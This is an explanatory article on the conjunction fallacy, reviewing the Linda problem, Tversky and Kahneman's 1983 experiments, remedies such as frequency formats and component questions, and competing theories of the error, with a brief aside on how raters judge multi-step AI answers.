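# Reducing conjunction errors: frequency formats, side-by-side comparison and judging the parts separately

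## Conjunction errors and the four ways of reducing them

The Linda problem is a question from the psychology of judgement that most people answer in a way that violates the rules of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) begin it with a description of a fictional woman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations.

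Under the sketch come eight statements about what Linda does now, which the respondent has to put in order of probability. Six of them can be ignored for the moment (she teaches in an elementary school, she sells insurance, and so on). The other two are "Linda is a bank teller" and the longer "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

Most people judge the second more probable than the first. It cannot be.

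### The conjunction rule

The second statement is a conjunction, a statement that two or more things are all true. Its components are the things it joins, here that Linda is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement. The conjunction rule is that a conjunction is never more probable than any of its components. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B), where P stands for probability. A judgement that breaks the rule is a conjunction error. Psychologists usually call it the conjunction fallacy when one person makes it with both statements in view.

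The conjunction rule can be shown by counting people. If 100 women in a hall all fit the sketch of Linda and five of them are bank tellers, those five can be asked to stand by a wall. When the active feminists at the wall raise a hand, there may be no hands, three or all five, but there can't be six, because every feminist bank teller is one of the five bank tellers. The feminist bank tellers therefore can't outnumber the bank tellers.

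The same argument works for probabilities. Bank tellers are either active feminists or not, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). If the last term is zero, because every bank teller like Linda is also an active feminist, the two statements are equally probable, which the conjunction rule allows.

The conjunction rule holds whether or not the components are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not change the probability of the other. Textbooks sometimes justify the rule by multiplying the components' probabilities, as do Marshall and Meins (2026) in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, but multiplying gives the right answer only when the components are independent. Marshall and Meins use the example of a red queen, which is a less likely draw from a pack of cards than a red card or a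 queen. Colour and rank are independent, so multiplying works: 1/2 × 1/13 = 1/26. It fails for colour and suit, which are not independent. Half the cards are red and a quarter are hearts, but the probability of drawing a card that is both red and a heart is 1/4, not 1/8. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the rule also holds in several alternatives to standard probability theory, so a respondent cannot easily justify violating it by preferring a different notion of probability.

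Tversky and Kahneman put the error down to representativeness, which is how well a statement fits a description or stereotype, and which people may use in place of probability. The sketch of Linda fits an active feminist well and a bank teller badly, so adding feminism to the bank teller improves the fit while it can only lower the probability. (Other psychologists have proposed rival explanations, several of which turn on what readers take "and" and "probable" to mean.)

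### Four changes to the question

Question writers can change how a problem is presented, though not what people find typical of a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried early forms of four such changes, and later researchers have studied all four at length. Each change below starts from the same plain question, which follows the description of Linda.

| Version | What the judge reads | What has changed |
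|---|---|---|
| Plain question | How probable is it, from 0% to 100%, that Linda is both a bank teller and an active feminist? | Nothing yet. The judge sees only the conjunction. |
| Counts | Imagine 100 women who fit this sketch. How many of them are both bank tellers and active feminists? | The judge gives a number of women, not the probability of a fact about one woman. |
| Side-by-side comparison | (1) Linda is a bank teller. (2) Linda is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Which is more probable, or are they equally probable? | The component now stands next to the conjunction. |
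| Probabilities for each part | How probable is it that Linda is a bank teller? That she is an active feminist? That she is both? | The judge commits to a figure for each component before reaching the conjunction. |
| Visible nested sets | A large circle contains all the bank tellers. A small circle, wholly inside it, contains the feminist bank tellers. How probable is it that Linda belongs in the small circle? | The page shows that one group lies within the other. |

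A frequency format is a question answered with a count, and the stated set of cases, here the 100 women, is its reference group. In joint evaluation one judge sees both statements, whereas in separate evaluation each judge sees only the conjunction or only the component. Component elicitation means asking for the probability of each component before or alongside that of the conjunction. Two sets are nested when one lies wholly inside the other.

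In separate evaluation, each person judges only one statement, so group averages can break the conjunction rule without anyone contradicting themselves. Suppose one group sees only the conjunction and gives it 20% on average, while another sees only "Linda is a bank teller" and gives it 10%. A researcher can still call this a conjunction error, but only at the level of the groups.

The four remedies overlap. Component elicitation includes joint evaluation, because a judge who fills in three figures sees all three statements. But a judge can evaluate two statements jointly without component elicitation, by picking the likelier one without putting a number on either. Counts can be used alone or with any of the other remedies, and a judge who sees only the second row of the table never has to think about the total number of bank tellers.

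The table includes the word "both" because "and" in ordinary English often adds groups together, as Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) observe in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*. For example, someone who invites friends and colleagues to a party is not inviting only the colleagues who are also friends. A reader who takes "bank tellers and active feminists" in that way is counting everyone in either group, so the total can correctly exceed the number of bank tellers.

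None of the remedies adds any facts about Linda, so a person who thought 10% was a fair estimate for "bank teller" beforehand has no reason to revise it. The remedies can make it easier to notice how the two answers must be related, but this does not make either answer right.

### Coherence and accuracy

A person's probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another and with the rules of probability. A judgement is accurate if it agrees with what is true, or with how often it is true. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call coherence and "correspondence", their word for accuracy, the gold standards against which researchers gauge judgement.

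If a survey found that 5 of the 100 women were bank tellers and that 3 of those 5 were active feminists, Anna's estimates of 40 bank tellers and 30 feminist bank tellers would be off by 35 and 27, even though they obey the conjunction rule. Ben made a conjunction error when he estimated 4 bank tellers and 5 feminist bank tellers, but he would be off by only 1 and 2. His estimates would therefore be the better ones to rely on.

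*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, compares two people's beliefs about whether HIV causes AIDS. The first is 99% sure that it does not and 1% sure that it does, so their beliefs are coherent. The second is 99.9% sure that it does and 1% sure that it does not, which is incoherent because the figures add up to more than 100%. Yet the second person is far closer to the evidence and would support treatment that saves lives.

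Coherence still has value. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) set out two formal links. Perfectly accurate estimates must be coherent, because the facts cannot contradict each other. Also, on reasonable measures of accuracy, every incoherent set of estimates has at least one coherent alternative that is more accurate however things turn out.

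Ben's figures show how the second link works. Replacing his estimates of 4 and 5 with their average, 4.5, makes the pair coherent, since the rule allows ties. If inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors, Ben's original pair scores 1 + 4 = 5 and the repaired pair scores 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. If the true numbers are t bank tellers and f feminist bank tellers, the repair lowers the score by 0.5 + t − f, and the conjunction rule ensures that t − f is never negative. Ben could therefore have made the repair before the survey, knowing nothing about bank tellers, and been sure it would improve his score. But the gain is modest, and the method does not help Anna, whose figures are already coherent but still off by 35.

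Researchers disagree about how closely the two standards go together in people. Mellers and colleagues describe them as loosely related in most studies. Zhu and colleagues hold that the link is always positive, though in some settings too weak for a study to detect. Either way, someone who has designed a question that produces no conjunction errors still has to check the answers against the facts.

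### Answer modes

The share of people who make a conjunction error also depends on how they are asked to answer. Researchers have used four modes: choosing the more probable statement, ranking a list, rating each statement on a scale, and estimating a number for each. The modes differ in how ties are handled.

A respondent may be convinced that any bank teller with Linda's past would be active in the feminist movement. She then considers the two statements equally probable, which is coherent. If the form makes her choose one and she picks at random, she will register a conjunction error half the time. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents share her view and the other 60 think "bank teller" is more probable. A choice question will show about 20 errors. If the same people give numerical estimates instead, the 40 write the same figure twice and there are no errors. Hertwig and colleagues cite a similar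 explanation from the psychologist Steven Sloman and his co-workers, who argued that ranking produces more errors because it forces a choice between the critical statements.

Asking people to rank the statements may add to the apparent errors. Hertwig and colleagues note that people nearly always rank things that do not overlap, such as universities or the world's richest individuals. A respondent used to such rankings may read "bank teller" in the list about Linda as "bank teller who is not a feminist". On that reading, ranking the feminist bank teller higher does not break the conjunction rule.

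Rating scales can hide conjunction errors because they permit ties. In some versions, Tversky and Kahneman used a nine-point scale running from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". A respondent who thinks "bank teller" has a probability of 1% and the conjunction 3% might well mark the lowest point for both, and her ratings would not show the error.

Estimates are the most informative of the four because they allow ties and preserve small differences. However, with estimates, trivial slips also count as errors. Someone who writes 5 for the component and 6 for the conjunction breaks the rule, as does someone who writes 5 and 60, so reporting only the percentage of people in error hides the difference between them.

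The answer mode may affect more than scoring. Wedell and Moro (2008), in *Testing boundary conditions for the conjunction fallacy*, conclude that the way people have to answer strongly determines how they think about a conjunction. Whichever view is right, error rates from choice questions and estimation questions are not comparable. A researcher who switches from percentages to counts and from choices to estimates at the same time cannot attribute the result to the counts.

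### Ratings of AI answers

Conjunction errors matter to people who rate the answers of AI systems, because "every step is right" is a conjunction. A language model that solves a problem often writes out a chain of steps, and the whole chain cannot be more likely to be free of mistakes than its weakest step, and is usually much less likely. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and mistakes occur independently, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%; without independence it can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Yet Tversky and Kahneman warn that a detailed scenario of linked, representative events may seem more probable than a subset of those events. In their example, an attorney fills gaps in a case with guesses about motive or method. Each guess can make the story more coherent but can only lower its probability. A fluent chain of reasoning is built in much the same way,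 so a rater might find the whole more believable than its weakest step, although this is an inference from the Linda problem, not a finding about raters. The danger looks greatest in whole-answer rating, where the rater gives one score or verdict for the complete answer and never has to say how sure she is of any part. In step-level grading she marks each step, which is close to component elicitation. Neither method settles whether the final result is correct, since a model can make a mistake on the way and still reach the right answer.

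## The 1983 experiments: what reduced the error and what did not

In the 1983 article that made the Linda problem famous, Tversky and Kahneman showed that people make conjunction errors, then tried many ways of preventing them. They tested more than 3,000 people, mostly students at Stanford University or the University of British Columbia, on dozens of problems. By their own account, they designed the problems to produce errors, so the 85% error rate on the Linda problem does not show how often people make these errors in daily life. The rates are more useful for comparing versions of a question, because the same researchers gave many versions to similar students. Some versions reduced the error rate much more than others.

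### Three kinds of test

The tests differ in how easily a respondent can see that one statement contains the other. An indirect test uses separate evaluation, in which one group judges the conjunction and another judges its components. It shows whether judgements obey the conjunction rule when nobody has prompted a comparison. In a direct-subtle test, one person judges both among other statements, so she can compare them but is not prompted to. In a direct-transparent test, the wording or layout makes the relation between them clear, which shows whether she obeys the rule when that relation is hard to miss.

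Tversky and Kahneman gave an indirect test to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which keeps a few large guesses from dominating, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. Adding the invasion, which supplied a reason for the suspension, more than tripled the estimate. A second pair of questions, about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, gave a smaller gap. The estimate was 0.36% when the question included a dramatic rise in prices and 0.22% when it did not. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that anyone who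 imagines such a fall already has a price rise in mind.

For the direct-subtle test, Tversky and Kahneman used the full list of eight statements about Linda and a similar list about Bill, a dull and compulsive man who might be an accountant, a jazz player or an accountant who plays jazz. Three groups with different amounts of statistical training ranked the statements by probability. On the Linda list, 89% of 88 undergraduates who had taken no statistics courses made the conjunction error, as did 90% of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one and 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones.

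Tversky and Kahneman had expected even untrained people to notice that "bank teller" appeared twice and to correct themselves. But the undergraduates gave the conjunction an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" an average rank of 4.4 (1 being the most probable), whether they saw both statements or only one. Joint evaluation therefore seems to have made no difference when the two statements were part of a longer list.

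Expertise in the subject did not help either. In another study, 103 internists ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient was a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung, ten days after a gallbladder operation. The list included partial paralysis, which is very untypical of such a clot, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the conjunction above the untypical symptom alone, and at least 73% did so on each problem.

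The instructions stated that the patient could have more than one of the conditions. This ruled out reading "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else", under which there would be no error. Of the 62 physicians whom Tversky and Kahneman asked how they had read the list, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of possibly several. A further 24 physicians discussed their own errors as a group. They did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

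### Transparent versions of the Linda problem

After these results, Tversky and Kahneman dropped the filler statements and tried what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations". The respondents in the first four rows below were undergraduates without statistical training.

| What the respondent judged | Answer mode | People | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" | Choose the more probable | 142 | 85% |
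| The same two statements | Rate each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and the conjunction | Rate each from 1 to 9 | 75 | 57% |
| "Bank teller" and the conjunction, as bets that pay $10 | Choose one to bet on | 60 | 56% |
| "Bank teller" and the conjunction, judged by graduate students with several statistics courses | Rate each from 1 to 9 | 64 | 36% |

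The rating scale addressed the objection that people choosing between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", because the question makes no sense to them otherwise. Rating each statement separately gives them no reason to read it that way. The error rate hardly changed, and the average ratings were 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for "feminist bank teller".

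Tversky and Kahneman also tried to get people to reflect by showing 58 students two arguments and asking which was more convincing. One argument was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and some bank tellers are not feminists. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she seems much more like an activist than a bank worker. 65% preferred the second argument, which is invalid.

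The "whether or not" wording, which makes explicit that the bank tellers include feminists, cut the error rate by about 25 percentage points compared with the plain rating task. Only 16% of the students rated the conjunction lower than the reworded component, and about a quarter gave the two the same rating.

Part of the effect of the "whether or not" wording may have nothing to do with sets. When separate groups rated one statement each, "bank teller" averaged 3.3, the "whether or not" version 3.9 and the conjunction 4.5, although the first two describe exactly the same women. Tversky and Kahneman infer that mentioning feminism, which suits Linda, made the statement seem more likely, and that some readers took "whether or not" as a hint that she leaned towards feminism. If the wording works by making the component sound more like Linda, it does not teach people the conjunction rule.

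*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) collects later trials of similar wordings, which gave mixed results. Messer and Griggs wrote "regardless of whether or not she is also active" and saw errors fall from 77% to 56%, close to the 1983 result. Macdonald and Gilhooly used "may or may not be active" and saw errors fall from 75% to 21%, but they also asked what would be true of Linda in ten years, so the wording was not the only change. Agnoli and Krantz used "may or may not be a feminist" and did not find the drop they were testing for.

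Betting removes the word "probable" and gives respondents a reason to think about when they would be paid. Tversky and Kahneman conjecture that this let some students discover that a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever the other bet wins, and sometimes when the other bet loses. The fair comparison is with the 85% who erred when choosing the more probable statement. Betting reduced the error by 29 points, but 56% still preferred the worse bet.

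A majority obeyed the rule only among people with statistical training, though training had made no difference when the same two statements were part of a list of eight. Tversky and Kahneman think training helps people recognise that the rule settles the matter, provided they can see it applies, but does not change which statement feels right. Interviews after the experiments support this. The untrained students had generally noticed that one statement contained the other, but did not see why that should decide the answer. One accepted the conjunction rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman compare such students to a young child who expects the amount of water to stay the same when someone pours it into another container, yet still judges that the taller container holds more.

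### Betting on a die

A critic could still say that Linda's story makes people misread "probable" or "and". To avoid both words, Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces (G) and two red ones (R), to be rolled 20 times. Students picked one of three sequences and would win $25 if it turned up on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence, GRGRRR, is the first, RGRRR, with a G in front. Any series of rolls that contains the second also contains the first, so a bet on the second can't win unless a bet on the first would too. The chance of rolling RGRRR in five rolls is about 0.8%, and the chance of rolling GRGRRR in six is about 0.5%. But the die comes up green two times in three, and the second sequence has a larger share of greens, so it looks more typical of the die.

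Of 260 students, 125 played for real money, which evidently did not help: 65% of them chose the second sequence, compared with 62% of those who only imagined the bet. Tversky and Kahneman then replaced the second sequence with RGRRRG, so that the two options began with the same five letters, and 63% of a new group of 59 still preferred the longer one.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer, following the psychologist Macdonald, suggest that students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens, in any order. On that reading, the second sequence is the best bet, with a probability of 8.2% against 4.1% for the first, so choosing it is not an error.

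Showing students a valid and an invalid argument had failed with Linda but worked with the bet on color sequences. The valid argument was that the longer sequence cannot occur without the shorter one, and the invalid one was about the proportions of green and red. Of 88 Stanford students, 76% picked the valid argument, compared with about a third for Linda. Tversky and Kahneman credit the combination of a game of chance and a bet, which directs attention to when each choice pays. The two trials also differed in smaller ways. The Linda students came from British Columbia and said which argument was more convincing, whereas the Stanford students said which argument, if any, was correct.

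### The health survey

The largest reductions came from a problem with no character sketch. Tversky and Kahneman told students that researchers had surveyed a sample of adult men of all ages and occupations in British Columbia. They then asked what percentage of the men had had one or more heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one or more heart attacks. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. The average answers were 18% for heart attacks and 30% for the conjunction, according to Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the technical-report version of the article.

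These students were already giving numerical estimates, and had both questions in front of them. Two changes to the wording brought the errors down, and the researchers tried each alone and then both together:

| | Questions on heart attacks and on the conjunction only | The same, with a question on how many are over 55 asked before the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers as percentages** | 65% errors (147 people) | 31% errors (159 people) |
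| **Answers as counts out of 100 men** | 25% errors (117 people) | 11% errors (360 people) |

Errors fell from the left column to the right because people were asked about the components, and from the top row to the bottom because the question used a frequency format. Each change cut errors by about half or more. The six-point gap between 31% and 25% could easily be chance with groups of this size, so the table does not show that the frequency format works better than component questions.

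The two changes seem to add to each other. If each one removed the same proportion of errors whether or not the other was present, the error rate with both would be about 12% (31 × 25 ÷ 65). The actual rate was 11%.

The table combines groups that Tversky and Kahneman describe as new ones, tested as the work went on, and they do not describe assigning students at random to the four versions. Students recruited at different times may differ in ability or in how much statistics they know. Knowing statistics matters, since only 28% of 62 advanced Stanford undergraduates who had taken a statistics course made the error on the original percentage version. Only a large difference between groups could turn 65% into 25%, but a smaller one could distort the comparison between the two remedies.

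The counts version also changed several things. "A sample of adult males" became "a sample of 100 adult males", which gave the students a reference group of known size. "What percentage" became "how many", and "the men surveyed" became "the 100 participants". Any of these changes might have helped. Hertwig and Gigerenzer later tested the elements separately using the Linda problem and concluded that the size of the reference group mattered little. The component question is a cleaner change because it left the other wording alone.

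Tversky and Kahneman ruled out one misreading. A student might take the second question to be about the percentage of men over 55 who have had a heart attack, which could well exceed the percentage among men of all ages. Tversky and Kahneman put that question to 55 other students, whose average answer was 59%. The students who made the error in the original problem gave the conjunction an average of 45%, so they were not simply answering the other question. Tversky and Kahneman think the link between age and heart attacks raised these students' estimates.

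In one experiment, students were asked which was more probable for Mr. F., a man drawn at random from a survey: that he "has had one or more heart attacks" or that he "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55". Of 115 students, 58% chose the conjunction. When the conjunction instead paired Mr. F.'s heart attacks with the age of an unrelated man, Mr. G., 29% of 90 students chose it. The change halved the error rate and so gives evidence about the cause of the error, but it can't help someone who has to ask about one man's age and health.

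None of these figures concern accuracy, because no one compared the students' answers with the real rate of heart attacks.

### Classes and properties

Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference between the Linda problem and the health survey by distinguishing classes from properties. A class is a set of cases, such as the men in a survey who have had a heart attack. Adding a condition visibly shrinks the set, because some of the men don't meet it. A property is something true of a single person. Adding feminism to Linda's description removes nobody from a set, and it makes the picture of her fuller and more convincing. The two kinds of description are logically equivalent, but Tversky and Kahneman argue that people represent them differently, and that mentioning a number of individual cases prompts people to picture one set inside another.

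The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it properly. Tversky and Kahneman tried arguments, bets and "whether or not" on Linda, and counts and component questions on the health survey. They don't report asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. The weak remedies might have done just as badly on the health survey, and the strong ones might have worked on Linda. Arguments and bets are the remedies they report for both Linda and another problem, the die, and the results were mixed. The valid argument did far better with the die than with Linda, but betting left more people in error with the die.

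The percentage version of the health survey fits the explanation poorly, because "What percentage of the men surveyed" is already a question about a class, and 65% of the students still got it wrong. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that people can overlook the relation between sets even in simple estimates of relative frequency. At most, the result is consistent with a class helping when people think of its members one by one, which a count may encourage more than a percentage does.

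Hertwig and Gigerenzer explain the contrast differently. Linda comes with a long description that has no bearing on a purely mathematical comparison, so a reader who assumes it is there for a purpose will take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The health survey contains hardly any description. This would explain why a question about one man, Mr. F., drew 58% errors while the same kind of choice about Linda drew 85%, although both concern an individual. It does less to explain the 65% on the percentage version, which does not use the word "probable".

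A smaller experiment in the 1983 article shows that asking for a count of concrete things does not always prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words of a given form they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, or about 2,000 words. The median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" (52 students) and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter (53 other students). Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the estimate for the smaller class was nearly three times as high, because words ending in "ing" are easier to call to mind.

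Each of those students saw one of the two patterns. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, note that the people for whom counts reduced the error in the health survey had answered both questions. The 25% error rate therefore reflects both the use of counts and the chance to compare the questions. Later experiments that gave count questions about Linda to separate groups often found the error again.

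## Theories of the error and the remedy each one predicts

Asking for counts and asking about each part separately reduced conjunction errors in the 1983 health survey, but the survey does not show why. Psychologists have proposed several explanations of the error, and each implies different remedies. If a question writer is wrong about the cause, a remedy that worked for a question about heart attacks may fail on another topic.

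### Representativeness, and the set reasoning that can override it

Tversky and Kahneman explain both why the conjunction appeals to people and why people fail to correct the error. They attribute the appeal to natural assessments, the comparisons people make as they read, whether or not anyone asks for them. Their example is the remark that Woody Allen's aunt had hoped he would be a dentist, which is mildly funny because the reader at once compares Allen with a typical dentist. People who read about Linda likewise compare her with a typical feminist and a typical bank teller before they reach the question about probability. They may use that comparison as their answer on purpose, let it influence their answer without meaning to, or not notice that they were asked for something else.

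Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 undergraduates to rank the statements by how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each class. Of these, 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Average ranks for resemblance and for probability correlated at 0.98.

People can distinguish how representative something is from how common it is when a question requires it. Of 105 Stanford undergraduates, 68% thought that weighing 124 to 125 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student than weighing more than 135 pounds. But 78% of another 102 thought that more female Stanford students weighed over 135 pounds than 124 to 125.

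On this account, the remedy is a cue that makes people think about sets. In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, Kahneman later described the error as substitution, in which people answer a question about the size of a set with an impression that does not depend on size. They sometimes correct themselves if the relevant rule comes easily to mind, but it is hard to know in advance which cues will make that happen. Tversky and Kahneman learned from their results that asking for counts reduced errors on the health survey and that "whether or not" did little to reduce them on the Linda problem. Identifying set cues from results in this way gives little help to a question writer, who has to choose a cue beforehand.

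Resemblance also can't be the only cause. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes experiments from 1991 by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen. One asked about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets, for which nobody has a stereotype. Another asked how likely it was that Linda was an active feminist and Bill played jazz, so there was no single person to compare with a type. People made errors as often on both as on ordinary Linda problems.

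### Nested sets

The nested-sets account is more specific about the cue. It holds that people reason well about groups inside groups, provided they can see the groups. Barbey and Sloman, in *Base-rate respect*, developed it for a different error, ignoring how common a disease is when judging what a positive test means. In one such problem, 46% of people found the right answer when given counts of women, compared with 16% when given probabilities. Barbey and Sloman argue that the counts helped by showing which groups of women were inside others. They distinguish quick, associative judgement based on similarity from slower reasoning with rules. Rules need the right notation, as long division works with Arabic numerals but not Roman ones.

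Several theories that rival the nested-sets account hold that the mind has a procedure specially suited to counts, perhaps one that evolved because our ancestors met information in that form. Their supporters agree with Barbey and Sloman that the sets must be visible, but disagree about whether counts then add anything. The nested-sets account predicts that a circle diagram labelled with percentages should reduce the error as much as a count does. It also predicts that asking for a count of feminist bank tellers should do little for someone who never sees the question about bank tellers. Neace and his co-workers suggest in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure* that frequencies may help indirectly, by getting people to picture one set inside another.

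It is an assumption that what holds for the disease problem also holds for the Linda problem. In the disease problem, people have to work out a ratio from several numbers, whereas in the Linda problem they only have to notice that one group can't outnumber another. Costello and Watts also object to accounts based on confusion between classes. They point out that the statement about Linda and Bill doesn't place anyone in a smaller class within a larger one, yet people make the error with it just as often. A defender could answer that the situations in which both halves are true are still a subset of those in which the first half is true, but that is harder to draw as two groups of women.

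### Misunderstanding the question

Hertwig and Gigerenzer doubt that most people who choose the conjunction are reasoning badly. These people may be answering a different but sensible question, because "probable", "and" and "bank teller" each have more than one ordinary meaning.

Suppose that 100 women like Linda include 60 active feminists and 5 bank tellers, and that 3 women are both. A reader who takes "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group counts 62, more than the 5 bank tellers. A reader who takes "bank tellers" to exclude feminists counts 2, fewer than the 3 who are both. Either reader would rank the conjunction as more common than bank tellers without making any mistake about sets.

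Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that Linda's life story leads readers to take "probable" to mean "plausible", drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners assume a speaker's words are relevant. The German word for probable, *wahrscheinlich*, comes from a Latin word made up of "true" and "similar", and the English "likely" once meant "similar" too. Like Tversky and Kahneman, they allow that people may be judging something like similarity, but the two pairs disagree about whether those people have misjudged probability or answered the question as they understood it.

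Hertwig and Gigerenzer derived testable predictions and later reported support for them. Asking how typical a bank teller Linda is should reduce errors on a probability question that follows, because participants have already had a use for the description. Replacing "probability" with "believability" should leave errors about as common. Asking for a frequency should reduce errors, and stating the size of the reference group should add little.

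If misunderstanding were the whole cause of the error, clear wording would be enough to prevent it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer claim only that it is a major cause. Evidence that it is not the whole cause comes from Tversky and Kahneman's problem about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title. Of 93 people, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more probable than "Borg will lose the first set". Another 56 students saw possible set-by-set results of the match and marked which statements each result made true. Almost all read the statements in the way the conjunction rule requires. This suggests that people did not make the error by misreading "and" or the shorter statement. However, the students who marked the results were not the people who had made the error, and the exercise did not test how people understood "probable".

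A variant of the misunderstanding account predicts instead that people may choose the conjunction even when they can see every count. In *The Bayesian Logic of the Conjunction Fallacy*, von Sydow (2007) suggests that people may take the question to be about which general description best fits a whole group. In one of his examples, 26 of 65 people have both features, 13 have only the first, 14 only the second and 12 neither. The conjunction is the smaller class, since 39 people have the first feature. But "they generally have both" fits the table better than "they generally have the first", which would lead one to expect about as many people with only the first feature as with both. People who read the question this way should therefore prefer the conjunction. Many did in von Sydow's experiment, though he had designed the task to make that reading plausible.

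### Averaging the parts

The error may also come from how people combine two judgements. Suppose someone thinks Linda is 90% likely to be a feminist and 10% likely to be a bank teller. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A person who averages the figures instead gets 0.5, which is too high even if the two are related, because the probability of both can't exceed the 0.1 probability that Linda is a bank teller.

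Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, propose a weighted version:

conjunction = w × (lower probability) + (1 − w) × (higher probability)

The weight w lies between 0.5 and 1, so the less likely part counts for more. With w = 0.8, the estimate for Linda is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which is nearer the truth but still impossible because it exceeds 0.1. The average of two unequal numbers is always higher than the smaller one, so averaging predicts the error even without a stereotype, as in the results with aliens. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) accept that people respond to similarity but trace the biases mainly to a habit of combining information by adding, which suits a mind that considers one piece of information at a time.

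If people average the component probabilities, asking for each one separately should not help much, because they will still combine them wrongly. The remedy is to change how the probabilities are combined. A form can ask for the probability that Linda is a bank teller, then for the probability that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller, and a computer can multiply the two. Memory aids may also help. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people's estimates moved closer to the product when they were given memory aids for the component probabilities.

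If people simply averaged the probabilities of the parts, they would make an error on every conjunction whose parts differ in probability. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues therefore add random variation, which sometimes pushes the estimate for the conjunction below the estimate for its less likely part. Because variation is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, the error rate should still be at least 50%. But Costello and Watts point to a 1996 experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon in which only about a third of answers were errors when both parts were unlikely.

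The results of the problem about Mr. F. and Mr. G. are also hard to explain by averaging. Errors halved when the heart attack and the age belonged to different men, although each part was as probable as before. An average of the parts doesn't depend on how they are related, so it is the same in both versions.

### How far the evidence supports a statement

Tentori and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people track how much the evidence supports a statement. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) explain and test this idea in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*. Support, or "inductive confirmation", depends on the difference between a statement's probability before and after the evidence. It is positive if the evidence raises the probability, negative if it lowers it and zero if the probability stays the same.

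In one of Tentori's problems, Ollie has a degree in violin performance. People judge how likely it is that he is an expert mountaineer, either on its own or combined with a second statement, which is that he gives music lessons or that he owns an umbrella. Suppose that 2% of people give music lessons but 60% of those with violin degrees do, and that 90% of people own umbrellas whatever they studied. The degree then raises the probability of lessons by 58 points and leaves the probability of owning an umbrella unchanged. If people average the probabilities of the two statements, the umbrella should inflate the conjunction more, because 90% is higher than 60%. If they respond to how much the degree supports the second statement, the music lessons should inflate it more. Tentori and colleagues found more errors with the music lessons.

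None of the four remedies changes what a violin degree is evidence for, so the theory gives no direct reason to expect much from them. If the theory is right, a form with separate boxes for "how strongly does this evidence support the statement?" and "how probable is the statement?" might help, because people could record a strong impression of support without raising their probability estimate. That is an inference from the theory, which is itself in some doubt. Fisk and colleagues asked 80 students and staff to estimate probabilities in five problems and to mark the degree of support on a scale. Stronger support went with higher estimates for the added statement, but support had no significant association with conjunction errors or with the estimates for the conjunction. Their version of the Ollie problem used only the music lessons, so it did not repeat the comparison with the umbrella.

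### Probability plus noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, start from the opposite assumption, that people estimate probabilities in the right way but make random slips. To judge how likely an event is, a person goes through remembered cases and counts those that fit. Each time, there is a small chance d that she misreads a case, taking a yes for a no or a no for a yes. If the true share of fitting cases is p, her estimates will average

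(1 − 2d)p + d

Suppose she remembers 100 women like Linda, 10 of whom are bank tellers, and d is 0.1. On average, she recognises 9 of the 10 tellers and mistakes 9 of the other 90 women for tellers. She counts 18 tellers, so she judges a probability of 0.10 to be 0.18. Rare things look more common than they are because there are many other cases to misread. By the same reasoning, very common things look rarer than they are.

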